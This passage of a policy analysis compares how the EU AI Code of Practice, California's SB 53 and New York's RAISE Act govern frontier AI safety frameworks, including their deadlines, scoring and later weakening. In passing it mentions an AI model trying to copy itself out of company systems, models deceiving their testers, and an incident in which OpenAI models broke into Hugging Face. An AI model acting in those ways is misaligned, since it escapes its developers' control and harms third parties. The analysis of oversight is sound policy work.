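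For most of these companies, the safety chapter probably has no practical effect, because it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led its drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 training operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or add other criteria. If the Commission does neither, a chapter written for a few very large companies could apply to many smaller ones.

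Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*). However, the European Commission lists Meta among the companies that committed to a separate code on marking AI-generated content in 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories to the general-purpose code.

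Kaplan is right that Article 55 does not require a framework, a forecast of future capabilities or a risk committee on the board, all of which appear in the Code. But a voluntary document can reasonably go further than the law. His objection would be much stronger if the Commission treated the absence of a framework as a breach in itself.

Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it provides in the EU. It has published its own safety framework and could offer that as evidence, along with test results and security records. It would have to persuade the Commission that this material was adequate, without an agreed format to follow.

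### The framework and its deadlines

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, each divided into more specific measures. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, begin with a commitment to adopt a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. Signatories promise to create it, implement it, keep it up to date and give the AI Office access to it. The framework must describe, at a high level, the company's current and planned measures for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It must also contain:

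- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick extra tests, and why it chose them;
- the criteria by which it will judge a risk acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that passes the highest risk level its models have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on its decisions to go ahead with a model, and how;
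- who inside the company is responsible for what;
- how it will update the framework.

SB 53 has no equivalent to the estimate in this list. A company can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions. If a developer expects that within a year it will have a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the AI Office should learn this before the model exists.

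The company must "confirm" its framework, meaning approve it through its own internal process, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. It must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it.

Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and plans to release its model in May. It has to confirm its framework by 1 March. If it plans to release the model on 1 March instead, it has to confirm the framework by 15 February and get it to the AI Office by 22 February, a week before the release. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office to read or approve the framework before releasing the model.

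### From a list of risks to a decision

Signatories start by listing the ways in which a model might cause the kinds of harm named in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. They consider, for example, how fast each risk could materialise and whether the harm could be reversed, and then decide which risks on the list are systemic risks of that particular model. They have no such choice about four risks, which every signatory must examine:

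- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three resemble the dangers in the American definition of catastrophic risk, while manipulation has no counterpart there.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about and gathers evidence on how likely they are. Some of that evidence isn't specific to the model, such as past incidents or interviews with experts. The rest comes from testing the model, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows ratings such as "moderate" instead of numbers (Samwald et al.), which is understandable given the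 state of the science but makes it hard to compare companies' estimates. After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators access to it.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, so if a model falls just short of a tier for biological weapons, the company has to allow for the possibility that its testers missed some of what the model can do, or that users will find a way around the safeguards.

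Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first take appropriate measures, which can mean holding the model back, restricting access or withdrawing it from the market, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This may be the most important difference from SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before deployment but does not itself forbid the release of a model the developer considers too dangerous. The European promise also covers development and internal use, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

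Under the Code, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office. The Code does not set a maximum level of risk.

### Safeguards and the people responsible for them

The Code distinguishes safety mitigations, which limit what a model does for its users, from security mitigations, which stop people from stealing it. Its examples of safety mitigations include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Signatories choose their own methods, but the safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

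The security commitment is more specific. A signatory must name the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define these as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, and who already have substantial hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. An intelligence service could easily spend more. Signatories must also guard against insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

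Signatories must also divide responsibility for systemic risk among their staff and directors. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and checking that work | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
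| Assuring the board that the system works | The head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

The separation between the second and third rows matters most. A head of research who wants to release a model has a reason to play down its risks, so the Code requires another executive to check the assessment. The company must give these people enough staff, money and computing power to do their work. It must also promote a healthy "risk culture". One sign of this, according to the Code, is that the company does not retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities.

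SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's internal governance but does not suggest a structure. The Code's approach is more useful to a regulator, who can ask who the chief risk officer is and check whether that person also runs a product team.

### A report on each model

The framework sets out a signatory's general approach. For each model, the signatory must also write a Safety and Security Model Report showing how it applied that approach. One report may cover several models if they are too closely connected to explain separately.

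The main part of the report is a detailed justification of the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The company also has to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that a model is safe because it cannot work independently for more than a few hours. If a later update allowed it to work for days, the AI Office could cite the company's report and ask for a new assessment.

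The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. For each relevant test, it must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its best examples, though five samples prove little about a test with thousands of questions. The AI Office can ask for more. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It must report findings that could change the risks more widely, such as a new training method or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

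A company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may make only the redactions that national security law requires. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay. In that case, a model could be in use for three weeks before any official sees its full test results.

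A company must update the report if something materially undermines the report's justification. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

### Submission instead of publication

Samwald and colleagues require signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Even then, a company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models qualify as "similarly safe or safer", a category based on comparison with a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. California puts publication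 first:

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework | Goes to the AI Office without redactions | Stays with the developer if the published version has redactions |
| Public version of the framework | A summary, if the Code's condition applies | The framework itself, with any permitted redactions |
| Report on each model | Detailed report to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition | Shorter transparency report that the developer publishes |

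The Code does not specify who decides whether a public summary is necessary, so the company presumably makes the first judgement. Publication can help to assess risk because outside researchers sometimes find mistakes that a company and its regulator have missed. A company could argue that a public summary would add nothing because the AI Office already has everything, but this reading seems weaker, since all the Code's commitments are to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Still, the condition is vague enough that a company could publish very little without clearly breaking its promise.

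Submitting a framework to the AI Office lets a company explain exactly how it protects a model's weights without revealing those details to potential thieves. Article 55 requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. But outsiders can't read a confidential framework to check whether the company follows it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because the framework was public. If OpenAI had published only a summary, it might have left out the disputed passage.

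The European system therefore depends on officials having the time and skill to read what companies send them. The experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's staff but wanted many more of them, including 100 people in its AI safety unit. The 2026 amendments require the office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

Companies covered by both the Code and California's SB 53 have to publish a framework under SB 53, and anyone in Europe can read it. One document might serve both purposes, and METR (2025) has drafted an example framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53. But a developer could send the AI Office a longer version than it publishes, because the Californian document need not include, for example, its plans for dealing with harmful manipulation.

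### Is the Code "quasi-law"?

Some features of the Code make it look like law in practice. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and has to design its own way of proving that it does. The Commission will judge that proof, probably by comparing it with the Code, which it has already declared adequate. Recital 117 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls codes "a central tool for the proper compliance" with these duties. Signatories may also receive smaller fines, so refusing could be expensive. The US administration went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported.

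That accusation is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal to sign the Code or xAI's decision to sign only one of its three chapters. Neither company had to sign the whole Code to sell in Europe, though we do not yet know how hard the Commission will make it to comply by other means.

If a signatory and a non-signatory released similar models without writing frameworks, the signatory would have broken an explicit promise and could no longer claim that following the Code shows its compliance. The non-signatory could argue that its tests, safeguards and security satisfy Article 55 without a framework. The Commission would probably have to show that either company breached the Act itself before punishing it for how it manages risk, because Article 55 does not make it an offence to break the Code. In California, however, failing to publish a framework or to follow it is itself a violation.

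"Quasi-law" is therefore a fair description of the Code for companies that have signed it, as long as the word does not suggest that every broken commitment breaches the Act. For other companies, the Code is closer to official guidance, which they can ignore if they have a good alternative.

Even for signatories, the pressure to comply will depend on enforcement. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They found that only the EU legally required companies to evaluate the models they build. They also discuss researcher Anton Leicht's argument that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. If companies come to believe that the Commission will not enforce Article 55, the Code will also lose most of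 its force, because the main reason to sign it is to satisfy that article.

The Code may also influence companies outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that its safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that signatories will follow the Code everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market is expensive. The other is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Both seem partly right. A company that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons will probably keep that training in every country, but it does not need to send its Model Report to anyone outside the EU.

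The Code's legal role is also temporary, because Article 55 lets providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with that standard would give providers a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not. The Code would then lose its legal function, though providers might still use it as a guide.

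## How good must the plan be?

A company could publish a framework, follow it fully and still do little to reduce a serious risk, because the framework promised too little. The laws of California and New York set no minimum level of safety for frameworks, and Illinois follows their pattern. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to setting a standard, since signatories must justify their decisions about risk and keep up with the state of the art. Article 22, the repealed climate provision, went further by tying each company's plan to a goal the company had not chosen.

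### The American laws leave the level to the developer

On dangerous capabilities, the New York State Senate copied California's requirement to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Each developer chooses its own thresholds. Suppose one company applies its strictest safeguards as soon as a model can help a biology student make a known pathogen, while another waits until a model can design a new pathogen by itself. If both describe their thresholds, neither law gives officials a reason to reject the second company's.

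The list of required topics includes the "adequacy of mitigations", which the developer must review when it decides whether to deploy a model. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, read this as requiring the company to explain why it believes its precautions are adequate. That goes a little further than the text, and even on their reading the company only has to satisfy itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes one outside standard, which is voluntary. California encourages developers to make the disclosures in their transparency reports "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices".

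*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nothing in SB 53 stops a large company from writing, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That probably overstates the problem slightly, because a document without any protocols for managing catastrophic risk arguably isn't a framework under SB 53's definition. But a company could get around this objection with one short test, one filter on the model's outputs and a sentence about when to use them. The group also points out that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, unless the company's own framework promises to.

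New York briefly had a stricter rule. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the act required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could have applied that reasonableness test even to a company that had made no promises about those risks.

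The 2026 amendments repealed this standard. The act's findings still state that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but findings explain a law's purpose and impose no duties. The act leaves duties under other laws in place, so if a model contributed to a disaster, victims could presumably still sue for negligence. A court would then apply a standard of reasonable care, whatever the company's framework contained, but only after the harm had occurred.

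### The Code's moving standard

Signatories to the EU Code also choose how much risk to accept, but the Code requires them to justify how their use of measurable capability tiers ensures that each systemic risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable (Samwald et al.). The company that waited for a model to design a new pathogen would have to explain to the AI Office why it could accept a model that helped students make known pathogens.

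CSET (2025) considers it critical that companies set these limits in advance. A company that decided how much risk to accept only after seeing its test results could pick whatever limit allowed the launch. Under the Code, a company can still revise its framework, but it must record the change and the reason.

The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", and so must the company's methods for testing models and estimating risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology. It goes beyond best practice, which the Code defines as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. A company therefore can't defend a weak test merely by showing that its rivals use it too. It may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. It must be able to justify its choices to the AI Office on request.

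This standard can rise as research improves, even if nobody amends the Code. However, it compares a company's methods with those of the rest of the field, which may all be poor. If nobody has a good way to detect a model that deceives its testers, a company can use the best available method and still miss the deception. The separate requirement to find the risk acceptable should make the company cautious in that case, but that requirement depends on the company's own criteria.

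The company first judges for itself whether its framework is good enough. The AI Office then reads the framework and the report on each model, and can dispute the reasoning. In a formal case, the Commission would probably still have to show a breach of Article 55 itself. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can ask whether a company kept its promises, but cannot punish it for making promises that were too weak.

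### The 1.5 °C benchmark

Under Article 22, a company had to use its "best efforts" towards the 1.5 °C goal, and its plan had to set targets for 2030 and every five years after that up to 2050. The company had to base these targets on conclusive scientific evidence and include absolute cuts in greenhouse gas emissions where appropriate. Missing a target was not in itself a breach, but a company whose plan never aimed at 1.5 °C would have broken the law even if it followed the plan faithfully.

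Outsiders can judge a climate plan against an external benchmark. Climate scientists have estimated how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit for a given chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and so how quickly emissions must fall. If a cement company planned to increase its emissions until 2045, a campaigner could object without seeing any internal documents, because hardly any way of sharing out the remaining emissions would allow it. Closer cases would be harder, because people disagree about how to share them. Governments agreed on a temperature goal in Paris, but they have not agreed on an acceptable level of catastrophic risk from AI, and no one can reliably convert a model's test results into the probability of an attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a numerical limit: less than a 1% chance per year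 of more than $500 million in economic damage. A legislature could easily write that limit into a statute, but with present methods developers and critics would struggle to show whether it had been met.

| Rule | What the company must achieve | Who sets the level | Who judges whether it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's current RAISE Act | No stated level of safety | The developer | The developer |
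| RAISE Act of December 2025 (repealed) | Reasonable protocols, and no release that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | The legislature, in general terms | A court |
| EU Code | Risks that the company can justify as acceptable, with state-of-the-art methods | The developer, with reasons | The developer, then the AI Office |
| Article 22 (repealed) | Best efforts towards a business compatible with 1.5 °C | The EU, using the Paris goal | A national supervisory authority |

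Legislators repealed both the New York standard and the climate standard before any court could apply them. Arguments about how a substantive standard would affect AI developers therefore rest mostly on reasoning, and on some evidence about what companies write when they are free to choose.

### What researchers found when they scored the frameworks

The most detailed evidence comes from Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one and had done so. They used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

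A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it set out a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than sentences with "may". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, then gave the areas equal weight in the overall score.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a framework would score if it combined the best provision that any of the companies had adopted on each criterion:

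| Area | Median | Highest score by one company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The most common gap was in looking for previously unknown risks. Nine companies scored 0% on this, and the others scored at most 10%. Companies also tended to describe the risk they would accept in words such as "severe", without conditions that an outsider could check. None stated an acceptable combination of probability and harm. They were vague about how well their safeguards had to work. For example, no company promised that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards would succeed.

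Precautions against losing control of a model were especially weak, with a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The frameworks were also weak on independent internal checks. Seven of the twelve contained nothing on internal audit, and eight contained nothing on an executive with specific responsibility for risk.

Even a framework that scored 8% could comply with SB 53 if it described the developer's approach to every required topic. A low score also doesn't prove that the company is careless, since the researchers read only the frameworks and a company may do more than it publishes. The researchers call their criteria aspirational, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop good practice. But the scores may make some companies look better than they are, because the researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment,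 not how good the commitment was. A company could get credit for a clear threshold that was much too high.

The ranking also depends on the researchers' own choices. Three of them had helped write the proposal from which they took the criteria, and SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. They placed Google DeepMind slightly below Meta, whereas Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments, which lowered Google DeepMind's score because its framework used more discretionary language. The exact ranking is therefore less informative than the gaps that nearly all the companies share.

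The study does not show whether the new laws have improved safety frameworks. It scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, rather than the separate framework Anthropic published to comply with SB 53, because the researchers considered the policy more comprehensive. If they are right, the SB 53 framework, which binds Anthropic in California, might have scored below 34%.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The companies' overall grades hardly changed. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 in December to 2.66, and OpenAI's from 2.31 to 2.28, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in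 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These scores cover much more than frameworks, so they are weak evidence about the laws, but they give no sign that a duty to publish a framework made the leading companies much safer in the short term.

### Flexible or prescriptive rules

Defenders of the American approach argue that any standard a legislature wrote now would soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. For example, a legislature might require every developer to test its models with a particular set of virology questions. Once all new models could pass, the test would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one, but companies would have to keep running it until the law changed. A company that chose its own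 test could replace it much sooner.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies disclose what they do and what they find, so that later rules can draw on the results. On this view, a law without a safety standard is a reasonable first stage, but they write that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter". Scott Singer, who led the writing of their report, was also a lead writer of the California policy report on which SB 53 draws, so he is partly defending an approach he helped design.

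Critics reply that a company can satisfy a duty to follow its own plan by writing a weak one. Penalties for breaking the plan add to the problem, since a company with a vague framework has few promises to break. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and conclude that current frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

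The defenders' best answer is that publication makes a weak plan visible. Stelling and colleagues could score the frameworks only because companies had published them, and the frameworks' combined score of 54% suggests that at least one company was already willing to adopt many of the provisions. A legislator can now ask why the other companies haven't adopted them. A statutory minimum written in 2025 might have been set close to the median, and companies might then have treated it as all they had to do. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. California may still get more from companies, since the level of detail in frameworks is, according to Ziosi and colleagues, one of the choices the state makes as it implements the law.

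But critics could ask for a duty to take reasonable precautions rather than a fixed list of tests. Such a duty sets a minimum and still lets the precautions change with the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants federal agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into binding standards, which officials could revise more easily than Congress could revise a statute. The argument about evidence is also weaker if frameworks are poor, because a company that runs few tests has few results to disclose. Waiting for better evidence is particularly risky when the disaster would be irreversible. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes, and Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on the same process.

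A reasonableness standard has its own problem, because experts disagree about what is reasonable. Hochul objected to the original RAISE Act partly because its obligations were not specific enough, and a company might have learned what the act required only when a judge ruled against it. The Code reduces this problem by having experts question companies before a disaster, if the AI Office has the staff to do so.

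The critics seem right that a legal minimum need not freeze the technology, but no one can yet set a sensible numerical limit on catastrophic risk, as the defenders seem right to point out. The best provisions combined score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risks and setting limits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. California could therefore require every large frontier developer to have an internal auditor, and a senior executive who is independent of the product teams and can challenge a release, without first deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

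## When must a framework be updated, and can it be weakened?

In California, and from January 2027 in New York, a developer can legally drop a promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need an official's approval, and the new version can be less strict than the old one. The EU Code is stricter, because a revised framework must still be state-of-the-art and keep risks at a level the company can justify. Under Article 22, a company could have rewritten its climate plan every year, but the plan would still have had to aim at 1.5 °C.

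### Reviews, triggers and progress reports

California requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The New York State Senate adopted the same rule. A developer can decide that no update is appropriate. It does not have to publish anything about a review that changes nothing, so outsiders can't tell how long the review took.

A yearly review is slow compared with industry practice. Anthropic's (2026) public log lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and a fifth followed on 8 July.

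Neither state defines the "material modification" that a developer must publish and justify. Dropping a test for biological weapons would clearly count, unlike correcting a typing error. If a company moved the final decision on releases from a committee to one executive, it would have to judge for itself whether the change was material. The laws name no events that require an update, but each framework must describe any criteria that trigger one. A developer can, for example, promise an extra review after a serious incident.

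The Code requires a signatory to assess its framework every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, and a serious incident or near miss. The incident can involve another company's model if the two models are similar. Other signatories may therefore have had to assess whether their own frameworks were still adequate when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

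In this assessment, the company considers whether its measures suit the risks of its current models and of the models it expects over the next 12 months. It also records each time it has not followed its framework since the last assessment, explains why, and plans a remedy if the same thing could happen again. If it then updates the framework, it must add a version number, the date, and a changelog explaining how and why it made the change. It must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the update. This deadline does not cover the assessment, so officials may have to ask for the list of failures.

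Article 22 required a company to update its plan every 12 months and describe its progress towards its targets. For example, if a steelmaker had planned to cut its emissions by 30% by 2030 and had managed 4% by 2028, it would have had to describe that progress in the updated plan.

The American laws don't require developers to report progress on the framework as a whole. A transparency report covers the steps a developer took for one model, and the confidential summaries the developer sends to the state, normally every three months, cover only its assessments of risk from internal use. If a developer promised in its framework to double its security staff within a year, it would be in breach if it failed to do so, but it would not have to report whether it had kept the promise.

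A developer can report whether it did what it planned, even if it has no equivalent of tonnes of carbon to report. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and by finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic says these goals are not "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. Even so, a reader can compare the plan with the result, which no American law makes possible.

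| | California and New York | EU Code | Article 22 (repealed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular duty | Review at least once a year | Assessment at least every 12 months | Update every 12 months |
| Events that require an earlier review | Only those that the developer names | Reasonable grounds to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it | None |
| Account of past performance | None for the framework as a whole | Record of failures to follow the framework | Description of progress towards targets |
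| Notice of a change | To the public within 30 days, with a justification | To the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog | In the yearly update |
| Limit on weakening | None | Framework still state-of-the-art, risks still acceptable | Plan still aimed at 1.5 °C |

### Thirty days with the old version on the website

A hypothetical developer has promised in its published framework that an automated filter will check every conversation with its most capable models for help with biological weapons. The filter is expensive and keeps blocking legitimate scientists. On day 0, the company's executives adopt a new version of the framework, under which the filter checks only new customers' conversations. The company releases a model under it on day 1 and publishes the new framework and its justification on day 30, the last day the law allows.

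| Day | Version that binds in California | What the public can read | What the Code would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probably the new one | The old framework | A changelog with the new version |
| 1 | Probably the new one | The old framework and a transparency report on the model | A finished risk assessment and a Model Report to the AI Office |
| 2 to 29 | Probably the new one | The same documents | The new framework to the AI Office by day 7 |
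| 30 | The new one | The new framework and the justification | Nothing further |

SB 53 does not settle which version binds between day 0 and day 30. It penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and the 30-day clause implies that a developer changes the framework before publishing the change. This suggests that the new version binds from day 0, so the release would be lawful even though it contradicted the only framework the public could read.

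The Attorney General could argue that the old version binds until day 30, because the act requires a developer to publish the same document that it complies with. The company would answer that this makes the 30-day period pointless, but the period would still help a company that tightens a safeguard, which could follow both versions at once and take up to 30 days to write up the change. The Attorney General's reading also serves the act's purpose better. But a court would probably hesitate to punish a company for using a period that the Legislature appears to have given it.

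The public might learn of the change earlier from the transparency report, which the company must publish by day 1. It must summarise the steps the company took to fulfil its framework for the new model. If the report described the filter accurately, a careful reader could notice the change by comparing the report with the framework on the website. If the company wrote only that it had followed its framework, readers would assume this meant the published version, and the statement would probably be misleading, which SB 53 forbids. If the report did not mention the filter, the public would probably not learn of the change until day 30.

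The dates would also be hard to check, because SB 53 does not require a developer to state when it adopted a change. If the engineers relaxed the filter on day 0 and the executives approved the new text only on day 20, the company would have broken its old framework in the meantime. But the documents it published on day 30 could look the same as if the approval had come first.

Under the Code, the company would have to complete a full risk assessment before the release and conclude that the risks were acceptable with the weaker filter. The AI Office would normally receive the Model Report, which describes the safeguards and their limitations, by day 1. The Code also requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. If that rule covers updates, which is unclear, a change on the day before a release would break the rule. European officials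 would therefore know about the weaker filter weeks before Californians did. The company might never tell the European public, since signatories publish summaries only in some circumstances.

A company that publishes a change some time after adopting it may be acting in good faith. Anthropic released an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. That update gave staff more ways to raise concerns. A delay matters much more when the company has relaxed a safeguard. California could provide that such a change takes effect only once the developer has published it. Developers could still act quickly, because posting a document online takes minutes.

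### Why enforceable promises may be weaker promises

A precise promise is useful to the public, but most of the legal risk falls on the company that makes it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. It considered the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. At the time, nobody could fine it for the delay. If the same deadline were in a framework under SB 53, finishing three days late would be a breach, and the company's lawyers would have a reason to make the next deadline longer or vaguer, such as "six months" or "regularly".

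Promises that are hard to keep can also affect how a company measures risk. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that the policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally if it had found that a model had crossed certain high thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

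At that point Anthropic risked its business and reputation, but not a legal penalty. A penalty would presumably increase the pressure. A company that gave in would be hard to catch, because test results near a threshold are often ambiguous and the company could defend either conclusion.

If enforcement makes companies promise less, we would expect them to have weakened their frameworks after the laws took effect, or to have promised less in their binding documents than in their voluntary ones. But companies also weaken promises because of competition, cost or new evidence. The revisions they made before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 give some idea of how much they would have weakened their frameworks without the law.

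### Revisions before the laws applied

OpenAI weakened an important limit while its framework was still voluntary, more than five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. It had previously said that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced that rule. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new version, the company might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised a sharper focus on the most important risks and "stronger requirements" for reducing them.

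Anthropic had made a similar exception for competitors earlier. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

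On 14 May 2025 Anthropic relaxed a security standard shortly before having to meet it. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision and activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Karnofsky writes that it would have been unrealistic, in the time available, to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights. If so, this suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet it.

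Later that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned a 2023 promise about the next level, ASL-4. The public version history did not highlight the change, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from that page to find it. SB 53 would now require a developer to publish a justification for a material change of this kind to its legal framework.

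Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The new version added harmful manipulation, which the EU Code had made one of its four compulsory risks in July. The timing suggests that the Code prompted the addition but does not prove it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore both weakened promises before any state could enforce them, and both had allowed themselves to take competitors' conduct into account. Any weakening in 2026 might have the same cause.

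### Revisions since January 2026

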